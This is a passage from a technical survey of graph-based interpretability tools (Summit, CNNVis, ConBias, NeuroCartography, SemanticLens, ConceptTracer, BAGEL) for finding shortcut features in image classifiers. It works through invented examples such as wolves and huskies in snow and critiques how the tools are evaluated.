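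A relation can fail the check because the network did not learn it, because Network Dissection misnamed a channel, or because the two resources word the relation differently. Passing is also weak evidence that the network learned the relation. If a network has one channel for wheels and another for bicycles, both may respond to an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, even if the network does not represent the wheel as part of the bicycle. The check is not independent either, because Visual Genome is one of CSKG's seven sources.

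Errors can also enter when CSKG links WordNet entries to Wikidata. *Consolidating Commonsense Knowledge* (2020) describes how a program retrieves 50 candidate Wikidata items for each WordNet entry, compares the descriptions, and links the entry to the most similar candidate. Tětková and colleagues have a person make that choice.

The main drawback of this method for finding shortcuts is that it keeps only relations that make sense to people. A commonsense graph is unlikely to connect pneumonia with a metal token on an X-ray. It may be more useful to examine strong associations that have no commonsense edge, although many of these would reflect harmless gaps in the graph.

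### Mining rules from explanations

Knowledge graphs can also help find patterns across many individual explanations. For a text classifier, an explanation method typically scores each word by how much it influenced a prediction. *Uncovering Semantic Bias in Neural Network Models Using a Knowledge Graph* (Nikolov and d'Aquin, 2020) argues that such scores do not reveal preferences that a model applies consistently across examples. Its method combines the explanations with facts from a knowledge graph and searches for rules that join several conditions with "and". The survey *Semantic Web technologies and bias in artificial intelligence* describes the process as mapping the influential inputs to Wikidata and grouping them by the facts recorded there. One resulting rule was that an Italian origin reduces the value of a painter's works.

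An invented example shows how such a rule might emerge. Suppose a classifier sorts descriptions of paintings into high and low prices, and the explanations cover 100 painters' names. For 40 of them, the name pushes the prediction towards "low". No single name appears often enough to attract attention. Wikidata lists 36 of the 100 as Italian, and 30 of these push towards "low", which is 83%. Among the other 64, only 10 do, or 16%. The rule is then:

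painter(x) and Italian(x) → lower predicted price

Nikolov and d'Aquin report that their rules explained a substantial part of the classifiers' behaviour and pointed to possible causes of errors when the classifiers were used outside their original setting. Such errors are typical of shortcuts. But a rule about nationality may reflect something else, such as the period when the painters worked. Missing facts can also hide a pattern, and the survey notes that knowledge graphs may lack information about less popular entities.

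Testing the method properly requires a model whose biases are known. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?* (2025) sets up such a test for rule extraction in language models. It plants biases of increasing complexity, so the researchers can compare the extracted rules with the biases they planted.

### ConBias: finding and correcting imbalances in the data

Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, present ConBias, which draws a graph of the dataset without examining any network. Classes and objects are the nodes, and the weight of an edge is the number of images that contain both:

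w_ij = Σ 1[i and j both appear in image n], summed over all images n

ConBias then looks for cliques, groups of nodes that are all joined to one another. For "beach" and "ocean", it counts the waterbird images that show both and the landbird images that show both. The difference is the imbalance, and the class with the lower count needs more images. The number of possible cliques grows exponentially with the size of the graph, so Chakraborty and colleagues limit them to four nodes. Even a small graph would be hard to read without the clique search. Their graph for COCO-GB, a dataset used to study gender bias, has only 81 nodes but 2,326 edges, 72% of the possible number.

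To correct an imbalance, the researchers use an image generator to create a background from a prompt such as "An image of a ocean and a beach". CLIP filters out poor results, and the program pastes in the original bird. The researchers then retrain the classifier on both the old and new images.

In the earlier example, ConBias balances the classes only if its concept list includes both "snow" and "bare ground". Snow appears in 90 of 100 wolf images and 20 of 100 husky images, and bare ground appears in the rest. If the list includes snow but not bare ground, ConBias would add 70 huskies in snow, so that both classes have 90 snowy images. But snow would then appear in only 53% of husky images (90 of 170), compared with 90% of wolf images. If the list includes both, ConBias would also add 70 wolves on bare ground, and each class would have 90 images with snow and 80 without it.

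Comparing raw counts can create a correlation that the original data did not have when the classes differ in size. Suppose there are 300 huskies and 100 wolves, and fences are equally common in both classes, at 10%. The counts are 30 and 10, so the formula gives 20 as the number of wolves with fences to add. Adding them would raise the share for wolves to 30 of 120, or 25%, while the share for huskies stayed at 10%.

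The definition also excludes the most extreme correlations, because ConBias compares only cliques that occur in every class. In the wolf and husky experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?*, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. A graph of those images would have no edge between "husky" and "snow", so ConBias would discard snow before comparing the classes.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested ConBias by retraining ResNet50 on three datasets. The table gives accuracy on test images that reverse the usual combinations, such as landbirds on water. RandAug applies random changes to the training images, and ALIA generates new images from descriptions written by a language model.

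| Training data | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | COCO-GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 44.9% | 40.5% | 51.9% |
| With RandAug | 60.2% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| With ALIA | 48.2% | 42.5% | 52.4% |
| With ConBias | 69.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |

The gains on Waterbirds and UrbanCars were large, but on COCO-GB accuracy was slightly lower than with the original images and close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the small number of added images, which they had limited to 260 to match ALIA. Accuracy improved as they added more images, up to about 1,000, and then declined.

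Part of the gain came from the image generator. When ConBias used ALIA's generator on Waterbirds, its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 60.5%, still well above ALIA's 48.2%. The larger cliques seem to contribute little. On UrbanCars, correcting only the backgrounds raised accuracy from 40.4% to 51.9%, and the full method reached 53.2%. When both the background and the accompanying object were unusual, accuracy dropped by 41.4 percentage points with the full method and by 38.0 with the background-only version, although the paper's text reports the smallest drop for the full method.

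ConBias diagnoses bias in the training images, so its graph would be the same for every network trained on them. The improvement after retraining suggests that the original classifier relied on some of the imbalanced concepts, but the graph does not show which ones.

### When a labeller mistakes fur for snow

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that reliable concept labels already exist. Random labelling errors mostly blur the differences between classes, but errors that depend on the class can create a false association.

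In a new hypothetical set of 100 wolf images and 100 husky images, 30 of each contain snow, so snow doesn't help tell the animals apart. In both the snowy and snowless images, 60% of the wolves and 10% of the huskies have white fur. An automatic labeller finds all the real snow but also mistakes white fur for snow.

| | Wolves | Huskies |
|---|---|---|
| Images with real snow | 30 | 30 |
| White animals without snow | 42 | 7 |
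| Images labelled "snow" | 72 | 37 |

The difference between the classes should be zero, but with these labels it is 0.72 − 0.37 = 0.35. At BAGEL's default threshold of 0.5, the data now support an edge between "wolf" and "snow". If a layer encodes both snow and white fur, a probe can learn to reproduce the labels, with a mean output of about 0.72 for wolves. The edge then turns green, as if the dataset and the model shared a bias, because both measurements use the same faulty labels.

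Most of the checks for a misleading probe would miss this. Calibration would match the probe's outputs to the wrong labels, and the probe would still distinguish wolves labelled "snow" from other wolves. A larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 images, the approximate 95% interval for wolves already runs from 0.63 to 0.81, while the true share is 0.30.

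Looking at the pictures would quickly reveal the problem, since 42 of the 72 wolf images labelled "snow" have none. The analyst can then correct the shares by checking a sample by hand and estimating the labeller's precision and recall:

true share = labelled share × precision / recall

Recall is 1 here because the labeller finds all the real snow. Precision is 30/72 for wolves and 30/37 for huskies, so both corrected shares are 0.30. The analyst has to measure precision separately for each class, because applying the whole dataset's precision of 60/109, or 55%, to both would give 0.40 for wolves and 0.20 for huskies. The analyst therefore cannot tell whether an edge is false from a single accuracy figure for a labeller, such as those in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*.

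### Shortcuts that nobody listed

A concept that is missing from the list gets no node, however much the network relies on it. If the pneumonia classifier's graph contained only medical findings, it would not show the metal token that identified a hospital. The graph could even suggest a different explanation. If that hospital also images more patients lying down, and "lying down" is on the list, the graph could show an edge between pneumonia and posture, although the network was using the token.

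Compression artefacts are harder to list because people may not notice them. Suppose the wolf photographs come from a website that compresses images heavily and the husky photographs from one that does not. A network could learn to recognise the faint block patterns that compression leaves, while an annotator would see ordinary photographs. Other features may be visible but have no name, such as a particular mixture of texture and lighting. An analyst can collect examples of such a feature but can't look it up in WordNet or describe it reliably to CLIP.

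One easy precaution is to add nodes for how the images were made, including the website, camera, scanner, hospital and file format. An analyst who saw an edge between "wolf" and one website would know to suspect compression, watermarks and anything else specific to that site, without having to name each one. The edge would not show which of these the network used, if any.

The analyst can also train a small classifier to predict the network's output from the listed concepts alone. If the classifier matches the network on only 70% of new images, the list may be missing something important, or the network may be using details that yes-or-no labels discard, such as the amount of snow. A match on 98% of images wouldn't prove that the list is complete, because listed concepts can correlate with unlisted ones that the network uses.

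### Discovering concepts automatically

Tětková and colleagues describe several methods that discover concepts automatically, without needing a list. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments and groups similar ones together. CRAFT takes random crops and breaks their activations down into a smaller set of recurring patterns. MCD looks for groups of directions in the network's activations. None of these methods names the patterns it finds, so the analyst has to inspect example images for each pattern and work out what the images have in common.

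Inspection works best when the pattern is visible and confined to one place. An analyst could easily recognise a metal token if the method grouped the segments showing it. Heavy compression affects the whole picture, so dividing the images of one class into segments might not isolate it. Even if a method found the pattern, an analyst looking at enlarged crops of wolves might mistake it for fur. Comparing the crops with similar images that do not activate the pattern would make this mistake less likely.

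*ConceptScope* (2025) gives more recent evidence that discovery can find biases without a prepared list. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a few active features, on the outputs of a large pretrained vision model. It then sorts each class's features by whether they define the class, form its context, or indicate a bias. The method recovered the known background bias in Waterbirds and found unannotated biases in ImageNet, including cultural biases and objects that often appear together.

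People can recognise all of these once they see examples, so the results do not show that ConceptScope would find a compression artefact. Its features also come from the pretrained vision model, not from the classifier that the analyst wants to examine. If the pretrained model does not encode small differences in compression, ConceptScope cannot recover them, even if the classifier depends on them.

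## How do tools draw a network's own components?

A component graph starts from the network's own parts, which are named later. It can therefore include a feature that nobody listed in advance, such as the metal token on an X-ray, if some component responds to that feature and an analyst recognises what the component is responding to. The main obstacle is size, because even a modest image network has thousands of channels and hundreds of thousands of connections between them. Each tool has to leave most of these out, and the choice of what to omit affects which shortcuts an analyst could see.

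### How Summit builds a graph

Hohman and colleagues designed Summit for InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. They treat nine of its layers as the main ones, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. Summit draws a separate graph for each class, with channels as nodes.

It begins by counting which channels respond most. For each image x and channel u, Summit takes the largest value in the channel's map:

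z_u(x) = max a_u(x, s), over all positions s

BAGEL uses the average instead, which can be the same for a picture with a strip of snow as for one that is slightly pale all over. In the earlier example of two such pictures, the maxima would be 4.9 and 1.0.

Summit then lists the layer's channels from most to least active, stopping before their combined share of the layer's total exceeds 3%. If the maxima in a layer add up to 1,000 and the largest are 12, 10, 8 and 7, Summit lists the first three, which add up to 30. The activation count A(y, u) is the number of images of class y for which channel u is listed. Hohman and colleagues point out that listing a fixed number of channels per image, though simpler, misrepresents images that excite one channel strongly or many channels about equally.

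Summit also counts connections. A convolutional layer computes each of its channels v by adding up one map from every channel u in the layer before, and each of these maps is u's activations convolved with a block of weights K_uv. The largest value in the map serves as u's influence on v:

influence(u → v) = max (a_u ∗ K_uv)(s), over all positions s

For every image, Summit records the five strongest influences on each channel. The weight of the edge from channel u to channel v, I(y, u, v), is the number of images of class y in which u was among the top five for v. Some connections take two steps because InceptionV1 has further layers between its main ones. Summit gives these connections the smaller of the two counts. If 300 images support one step and 120 support the other, the edge gets a weight of 120, even though the 120 images need not be among the 300. Because Summit combines counts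 across about 1,200 photographs per class, it could draw a path whose connections never all occur in one photograph.

The full graph has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges. To find the important ones, Summit runs Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. Its standard form is:

r(v) = (1 − d) p(v) + d Σ r(u) I(y, u, v) / Σ_w I(y, u, w), summed over the channels u

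Summit scores channels using a random walk between them. At each step, the walk follows an edge with probability d, favouring edges with larger weights, and otherwise jumps to a channel picked in proportion to p, which Summit derives from the activation counts. The score r(v) is the share of time the walk spends at channel v, so a channel scores well if it is often active or if other high-scoring channels feed it. After 100 iterations, Summit selects channels from each layer in descending order of score until they hold 7.5% of that layer's total score.

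The graph runs from layer mixed3a at the bottom to mixed5b at the top. Each node represents a channel and shows a synthetic image that strongly activates it. Larger nodes have higher activation counts, and thicker edges have higher influence counts. Hovering over a node shows the ten image patches that activate its channel most. Hohman and colleagues call this an attribution graph, a name other researchers have since given to a different method for language models.

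### The tench and the hands

The best-known result from Summit concerns the tench, a yellow-brown fish. In the early layers of its graph, Hohman and colleagues found no channels for fish or water but many for fingers, hands and people. Fish and scales first appeared in a middle layer, mixed4d, which showed only the body of the fish, without eyes, face or fins. One channel's image patches showed hands holding a fish, and its input channels included ones for "scales", "person" and "fish". The researchers then looked at the training photographs and saw that most showed a person holding up a catch.

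They compared this with the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. The lionfish graph had no channels for people, but it had channels for stripes and quills, which fed a channel near the end of the network for orange fish in water.

Summit computes its edges from the network's real weights and its activations on real photographs, so they show that the person channel contributed to the hands-holding-fish channel in many tench pictures. BAGEL's edges cannot show this, because they do not involve any connection inside the network. But Summit's graph stops at mixed5b and has no edge from there to the class score, so it does not establish Hohman and colleagues' claim that the "tench" prediction depends on the hands-holding-fish feature. A hand channel would appear in the graph because so many tench photographs contain hands, even if the last layer gave it no weight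 in deciding between a tench and another fish.

The researchers don't report switching off the hand channels or removing the hands from the pictures. Another test would be to show the network photographs of tench in tanks and of people holding other fish. If it missed many of the tench and called many of the other fish "tench", the hands would be a shortcut. The lionfish comparison can't settle this, because it varies the fish and the hands together.

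The influence formula takes the maximum of each contribution separately, and that maximum may lie far from where the receiving channel responds. The person channel might contribute most around a face at the top of the picture, while the hands-holding-fish channel peaks at the bottom. The formula also leaves out suppression. If a snow channel has only negative weights to a husky channel, its largest contribution is zero, and it will not rank in the top five if five other channels contribute positively. The graph would then have no edge to show that the network uses snow to rule out huskies.

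Channels that respond to almost everything also get high counts in Summit. Five channels appeared in the graphs of many classes although they detected features unrelated to the subject, such as the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues excluded all five and recomputed every graph. This makes the graphs easier to read, but a border left by a scanner or a particular website can become a shortcut, and excluding the channel that detects it would hide that.

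Comparing classes is a better way to remove what they have in common. When the researchers overlaid the graphs for black bears and brown bears, some of the shared channels responded to general bear features. In later layers, the graphs separated into channels for black and brown fur and faces. An analyst could do the same for tench and another fish that anglers often pose with. If both graphs contained channels for hands, the network would be unlikely to distinguish the two fish by hands alone.

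Even then, the graph can leave out rare features. If a watermark appears on 60 of a class's 1,200 photographs, its channel is likely to have a low activation count and may fall below the 7.5% cut-off, even if the watermark decides the prediction whenever it is present. Summit also has a slider that hides channels with low counts, which makes a crowded graph easier to read but can hide rare features too.

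### CNNVis: grouping neurons and bundling edges

Three years before Summit, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, dealt with clutter by merging nodes. Their tool, CNNVis, divides a network into groups of layers and shows one representative layer from each. Within a layer, it clusters neurons by their average activation on every class:

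ā_n = [ā_n(class 1), ā_n(class 2), …, ā_n(class m)]

CNNVis clusters neurons with similar lists and uses a few neurons to represent each cluster. For each neuron, it displays the image patches that activate it most.

It treats edges similarly. It averages the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately, so that they do not cancel out. It then looks for sets of clusters joined by edges of similar strength, starting with the strongest, and draws each set as a bundle. Weak edges stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

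Liu and colleagues built the tool to help experts repair networks, and these summaries suit that purpose. In one case study, a network stopped improving early in its training. The graph showed that most of the network's weights were negative, and further inspection revealed many neurons that output zero for every class. After the expert added a step that rescales the values entering each neuron, the network trained successfully and reached an average error of 9.43% on CIFAR-10. The diagnosis depended on seeing negative weights, which Summit's counts leave out.

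Clustering by class average is risky for finding shortcuts, however. In the invented dataset, 90% of wolf images and 20% of husky images contain snow, so a neuron that outputs 1 for snow and 0 otherwise has the averages [0.90, 0.20]. If another neuron does the same for long muzzles, and these are visible in the same proportions of images, its averages are also [0.90, 0.20]. CNNVis would put both neurons in one cluster, and the analyst could no longer separate the background from the animal. Users can drag neurons between clusters, but they would first have to notice that the cluster mixes two features.

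Averaging weights can also hide a strong connection. If two clusters share 100 positive connections, 99 with a weight of 0.01 and one with a weight of 5, the average is about 0.06, and the edge between the clusters might not be visible.

### Graphs made of correlations

The edges of a component graph need not follow the network's connections at all. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, join any two neurons whose activations rise and fall together, however far apart their layers are. The class outputs are nodes as well. The researchers run a sample of images through the network, reduce each convolutional channel's map to its average, and calculate an edge's weight as a Spearman correlation:

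w_ij = Spearman(activations of i, activations of j)

Spearman's coefficient compares the ranks of values instead of the values themselves, so it captures any relation in which one neuron's output tends to increase with the other's. It runs from −1 to 1. Horta and colleagues discard every edge below 0.3, a threshold they chose by trial to keep the graph connected. For MobileNetV2, an image network they tested on CIFAR-10, this left 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, which is about 2% of the possible pairs but still too many to read one by one.

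They therefore use Louvain, a community detection algorithm, to look for groups of nodes with stronger edges among themselves than to the rest of the graph. It put all four vehicle classes in one community and divided the animals into two, with deer, dogs and horses in one and frogs, birds and cats in the other. Changing a setting that controls community size merged the two animal communities. An analyst can't tell from these sensible-looking groups whether the network groups animals by their bodies or by the fields and skies behind them, since either would produce correlated activations.

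Horta and colleagues also ranked neurons by PageRank and removed them one at a time. In all three networks they tested, accuracy fell sharply when they started with the highest-ranked neurons and stayed high much longer when they started with the lowest. A simpler ranking, the sum of a node's edge weights, gave inconsistent results, and the pattern was reversed for a network trained on pictures of clothing.

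The removal test is valuable because it changes the network and measures the effect. But it tests the ranking of the nodes, not the meaning of the edges, and it measures only overall accuracy. A neuron that detects one hospital's metal token might correlate with few others and rank low, yet still determine the predictions for that hospital's patients.

Correlation solves one of BAGEL's problems because it compares classes. If each feature is either present or absent and the network always outputs the right class, the counts of wolves and huskies in the invented dataset are enough to calculate Spearman's coefficient. Snow has a correlation of 0.70 with the "wolf" output and gets an edge. Rocks, which were too rare for BAGEL's default threshold, have a correlation of 0.46 and also get an edge. Fur, equally common in both classes, has a correlation of zero and gets none.

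But the snow neuron would correlate with the "wolf" output at 0.70 even if this network classified every animal by its muzzle, because snow and wolves occur together in the pictures. The table applies the three designs to some invented cases, assuming that CNNVis gives each channel its own cluster and that at least five other channels contribute positively to the receiving channel.

| Invented case | CNNVis | Summit | Co-activation graph |
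|---|---|---|---|
| A snow channel is active in wolf pictures but has no weight to a wolf channel | No edge | No edge | Edge |
| A snow channel suppresses a husky channel through strong negative weights | Edge | No edge | No edge |
| A fence channel has a large weight to a wolf channel, but no picture contains a fence | Edge | No edge | No edge |
| A snow channel drives a later channel that has no effect on any class score | Edge | Edge | Edge |

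CNNVis shows what influence components could have on each other, given the weights. Summit shows which positive contributions were large on real images, and the co-activation graph shows which activations occurred together. In the last row, all three draw an edge for a connection that does not affect the prediction.

### NeuroCartography: one node per shared concept

Several neurons in a network often detect nearly the same thing. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups such neurons so that an analyst sees one node for "dog face" instead of several. Three of the researchers had worked on Summit, and NeuroCartography builds on Summit's method and uses the same network and images.

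NeuroCartography begins by finding the 200 images that activate each neuron most. For two neurons in the same layer, it measures the overlap between their sets of images, X_i and X_j:

s = |X_i ∩ X_j| / |X_i ∪ X_j|

Comparing every pair would be slow, so it uses a hashing method that tends to place similar sets in the same bucket. With the settings Park and colleagues chose, the probability that two neurons land together is

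1 − (1 − s³)^2000

This first pass groups neurons even when they have little in common. Two neurons that share only 36 of their 200 images have an overlap of about 0.1, but an 86% chance of being grouped, so neurons for cars may well end up with neurons for roads. A second pass therefore compares where in the picture the neurons are active, using the same overlap formula on positions instead of images. This should separate cars from roads, which occupy different areas, and also the snow and muzzle neurons that CNNVis would confuse. It would not separate snow from paleness, since both occupy the same area.

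Park and colleagues tested whether the groups made sense to people. They showed 244 online workers sets of six neurons, each represented by image patches, and asked which ones belonged together. Most sets contained five neurons from one group and an intruder from outside it. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for groups picked by hand. When all six neurons were random, the corresponding error rate was 30.6%, so people readily see patterns in unrelated patches. The groups are better than chance, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could use them to find a flaw in the network.

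A separate view places neurons on a map, with those that respond to the same images close together. A few lay far from all the others and turned out to detect watermarks. Park and colleagues explain that a watermark can appear on a picture of anything, so the neurons that detect it are not often active alongside those for any particular subject.

Watermarks are a well-known source of shortcuts, but they are hardest to spot with this method when they could help the network predict the class. If a photographer's signature appeared only on pictures of waterbirds, the neurons for the signature and for waterbirds would respond to the same images. The map would then place them together, making the signature harder to spot.

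NeuroCartography can also stimulate a group of neurons directly by setting every value in their activation maps to 1. It feeds the result forward without an image and shows which later neurons respond. Stimulating the "dog face" group in a middle layer activated later neurons for furry dog faces. Because the method uses no image, the effect cannot come from things that happen to occur together in the data. But a real image would never make a dog-face neuron equally active everywhere while leaving the rest of its layer inactive, so the network might behave differently on real images.

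### Components with several meanings

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Park and colleagues mention one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. NeuroCartography cannot split these neurons, so each shares a node with neurons that match only part of what it detects.

Edges are hard to interpret when a channel responds to more than one feature. Suppose a channel for "cat or car" feeds a channel for wheels. An analyst who has labelled the first channel "cat face" would see a puzzling association between cats and wheels and might suspect a spurious correlation. Missing a real spurious correlation is more serious. If a channel responds strongly to muzzles and weakly to snow, its ten best image patches could all show muzzles. An edge from it to a wolf channel would then look reasonable, and the analyst could overlook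 the role of snow.

Summit partly addresses this by generating four more synthetic images for each channel, chosen to differ from one another. These images may reveal a second meaning, but the channel is still a single node, and its counts combine all the meanings. An analyst could also sample patches from the middle of the channel's range instead of only the top, but would then have many more to look at.

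A sparse autoencoder might separate "cat face" and "car front" into two features, each with its own node. The features only approximate the original activations, so the graph omits anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce, possibly including a faint compression pattern. Granular Concept Circuits, a newer method, instead traces a separate circuit of connected neurons for each visual concept.

### SemanticLens: searching by description

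Recent tools let users search for components without reading a whole graph. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues introduced in 2025, places every component in the numerical space that CLIP uses for pictures and phrases. A user can type "snow" and get the components closest to that word. Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute that developed the tool, says it shows what a model has encoded and where, and links this to the training data and the model's decisions.

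The researchers used SemanticLens to audit a classifier for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors judge suspicious moles by the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution). In *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, Samek (2025) frames the audit as asking whether the model follows this rule. An auditor can search for components that match each criterion, then for components that influence the melanoma score but match none. A shortcut would be among these unmatched components, which SemanticLens links to the training images that may be responsible.

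An audit of this kind has an advantage over browsing because it starts with an expectation. But the rule is only a partial guide, because a single photograph cannot show how a mole has evolved, and diameter is hard to judge without a scale. A network could also have components for asymmetry and irregular borders and still base many of its predictions on something else in the picture.

*Ensuring medical AI safety* describes a ResNet50 trained on a large collection of skin images and analyses only the melanoma pictures, so that any clusters reflect different reasons for the same prediction and not different diagnoses. The method works back from the class score to compute a heat map for each picture, then groups pictures with similar maps. Some of the unusual groups contained pictures with a black circle around the mole, an artefact of the microscope. Nobody had to search for black circles to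 find these groups. The calculation also starts from the prediction, unlike a count of active channels.

SemanticLens also inherits CLIP's confusion of associated concepts, so a search for "snow" could return a component that responds to wolves. A tool that gave each component one averaged position might also miss polysemantic components. If a component responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the average of CLIP's numbers for the two could lie far from both, so a search for either might not find it.

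### ConceptTracer: searching with labelled concepts

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, avoid CLIP by using data that already has labels for each concept. Their tool has no graph. For every pair of a neuron and a concept, it calculates two scores:

saliency(i, c) = normalised mutual information between neuron i's activations and concept c's labels

selectivity(i, c) = saliency(i, c) / Σ saliency(i, k), summed over all concepts k

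Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and the normalised version runs from 0 to 1. A neuron has high saliency for a concept if its output reveals a lot about that concept, and high selectivity if it reveals little about the other concepts on the list, so a polysemantic neuron should have low selectivity. To rule out chance, ConceptTracer shuffles the labels many times and keeps only neuron–concept pairs that score higher than would be expected from the shuffled data.

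Knauer and colleagues applied it to TabPFN, a network for tabular data, which they used to predict outcomes for emergency patients, such as death or admission to intensive care. The concepts were 660 diagnostic codes at three levels of detail. With 192 neurons in each of 24 layers, that makes about three million neuron-concept pairs for each prediction task. A drawing of all these pairs would be useless, but a user can search for "heart failure" and see a ranked list. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any concept.

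The scores still reflect correlations in the data. In the invented dataset, a neuron could be active for every wolf and no husky while encoding nothing about snow. Its saliency for snow would be about 0.40, because wolves and snow usually occur together. Shuffling the labels would not expose the problem, because the association is real and shuffling would remove it. If snow were the only concept on the list, the neuron's selectivity for it would be a perfect 1.

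Adding the class itself to the list of concepts would help. The neuron's saliency for "wolf" is 1, so its selectivity would be about 0.71 for "wolf" and 0.29 for "snow". The analyst would then see that the neuron detects the animal. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity depends on which concepts are on the list and how many.

A ranked list also leaves out the connections between neurons. An analyst may find the neuron that best matches a concept without learning which components feed it or whether it affects the output. Knauer and colleagues suggest finding neurons related to a bias and reducing their influence, but they leave this to future work.

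## Do the graphs recover biases known to be in the data?

In the tench and fox case studies, nobody knew beforehand what the network had learned. Chorna and colleagues also ran a benchmark comparing BAGEL's results with known biases in the data. For each dataset, they took the five concepts most biased towards a class and counted how many BAGEL recovered from a network.

### BAGEL against two other methods

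The benchmark uses five datasets and eight kinds of image network, from the shallow AlexNet to the much deeper ResNeXt101. Only the cat and dog dataset has a planted bias, which is that its dogs are white and its cats are black. The score is recall, so finding four of the five biased concepts gives 0.8.

Chorna and colleagues compared BAGEL with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a class score is to moving a layer's activations in a concept's direction. If moving them slightly towards "snow" raises the wolf score for most wolf images, snow gets a high TCAV score for the wolf class.

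They also trained a sparse autoencoder. For each image they took the most active feature, then named each feature after the most prominent concept among its images. This naming rule may explain some of the autoencoder's low scores. If nearly every image shows fur, most features could be named "fur", and rarer concepts would never appear in the results.

The benchmark includes two versions of BAGEL. One compares the data with the network using the F1 score, and the other uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) score.

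| Dataset | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder | BAGEL, JS | BAGEL, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.800 |
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.883 | 0.800 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Huskies and wolves | 0.600 | 0.275 | 0.550 | 0.875 |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 0.575 | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

Chorna and colleagues conclude that BAGEL is often strong and consistent, and that it outperforms TCAV, which they find less stable. The table only partly supports this. BAGEL's F1 version beats TCAV on two datasets and loses on three, including the one with the planted bias. Averaged over all five, TCAV has the highest recall at 0.792, followed by BAGEL's F1 version at 0.755 and its JS version at 0.697. BAGEL would average 0.872 if we took its better version on each dataset, but an analyst who didn't already know the biases couldn't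 tell which version to take.

The two versions differ by 0.45 on cats and dogs and by 0.5 in the opposite direction on foxes. Chorna and colleagues do not explain why. One difference is that JS uses no threshold and treats any two equal probabilities as a perfect match, even if both are 0.05.

The claim about stability has better support. On the husky and wolf images, TCAV found all five concepts in VGG16 but only two in each of three other networks. BAGEL's F1 version found at least four in every network.

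Some of the published averages also don't match the results for individual networks in the paper's supplement. On foxes, the F1 version scores 0.60 in all eight networks, so the published average of 0.500 can't be right. On MonuMAI, the published averages for TCAV and BAGEL's JS version are nearly tied, but the individual results average 0.850 for TCAV and 0.950 for BAGEL, which is a clear lead.

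### Choosing the best block

Chorna and colleagues divided each network into five blocks of layers and calculated recall for each block. The scores above use only the best block in each network. Someone looking for an unknown bias could not choose a block this way, because finding the best one requires the list of correct answers. The supplement also gives each network's average over its blocks, and averaging those averages over the eight networks gives a different result.

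| Dataset | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder | BAGEL, JS | BAGEL, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.775 | 0.305 | 0.240 | 0.685 |
| MonuMAI | 0.630 | 0.545 | 0.805 | 0.800 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 1.000 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Huskies and wolves | 0.360 | 0.140 | 0.460 | 0.730 |
| Derm7pt | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.630 | 0.645 |

BAGEL's F1 version now leads TCAV on three datasets and has a higher overall average, 0.692 against 0.660. These figures are better evidence than the headline scores that BAGEL outperforms TCAV, but the lead is small and TCAV still does better on the planted bias.

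Taking the best block also raises the score a method could get by guessing. The published list for huskies and wolves contains 19 different concepts. A method that picked five at random would have an expected recall of 5/19, or 0.26, but the best of five such picks, made independently, would average 0.46. For cats and dogs, which have ten concepts on the list, the figures are 0.50 and 0.68. A score of 0.800 on that task is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the autoencoder's 0.450 is below both figures for guessing.

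These comparisons are rough because neighbouring blocks are not independent and the example graphs include concepts missing from the published lists. Chorna and colleagues also do not give the value of k for the "top-k" concepts that each method returns. A method that returned all ten concepts on the list would have a recall of 1.0.

### A perfect score without a network

The larger problem is that the correct answers come from the dataset. A program could count the concepts in each class, return the five most biased, and score 1.0 on every dataset without loading a network. BAGEL is partly exposed to this problem because its model probabilities can repeat the shares in the data.

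On four of the five datasets, the F1 version's best-block recall is identical in all eight networks. Perhaps the networks learned the same biases, since they were all pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same images. But the scores would also be identical if they depended mostly on the data. Running the benchmark on networks with random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

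The benchmark can also penalise a correct answer. If snow is among the five biased concepts but a network trained with group DRO learns to ignore it, a method that correctly leaves snow out loses 0.2 in recall. This matters particularly for TCAV, which measures effects on the class score. Its recall of 0.600 on huskies and wolves could mean that it missed two of the five concepts on average, or that the networks weren't using them.

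False alarms do not lower the benchmark score. A method that named the five biased concepts and ten harmless ones would have a recall of 1.0, even though two-thirds of its suggestions were wrong. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that BAGEL's red edges mark real biases.

Even the planted bias, that the cats were black and the dogs white, may not have been part of the test. The published concepts for cats and dogs include "whiskered" and "floppy-eared" but no colours. If the benchmark used that list, no method could have received credit for finding the bias. A longer list may have included colours, but Chorna and colleagues do not report which five concepts counted as correct.

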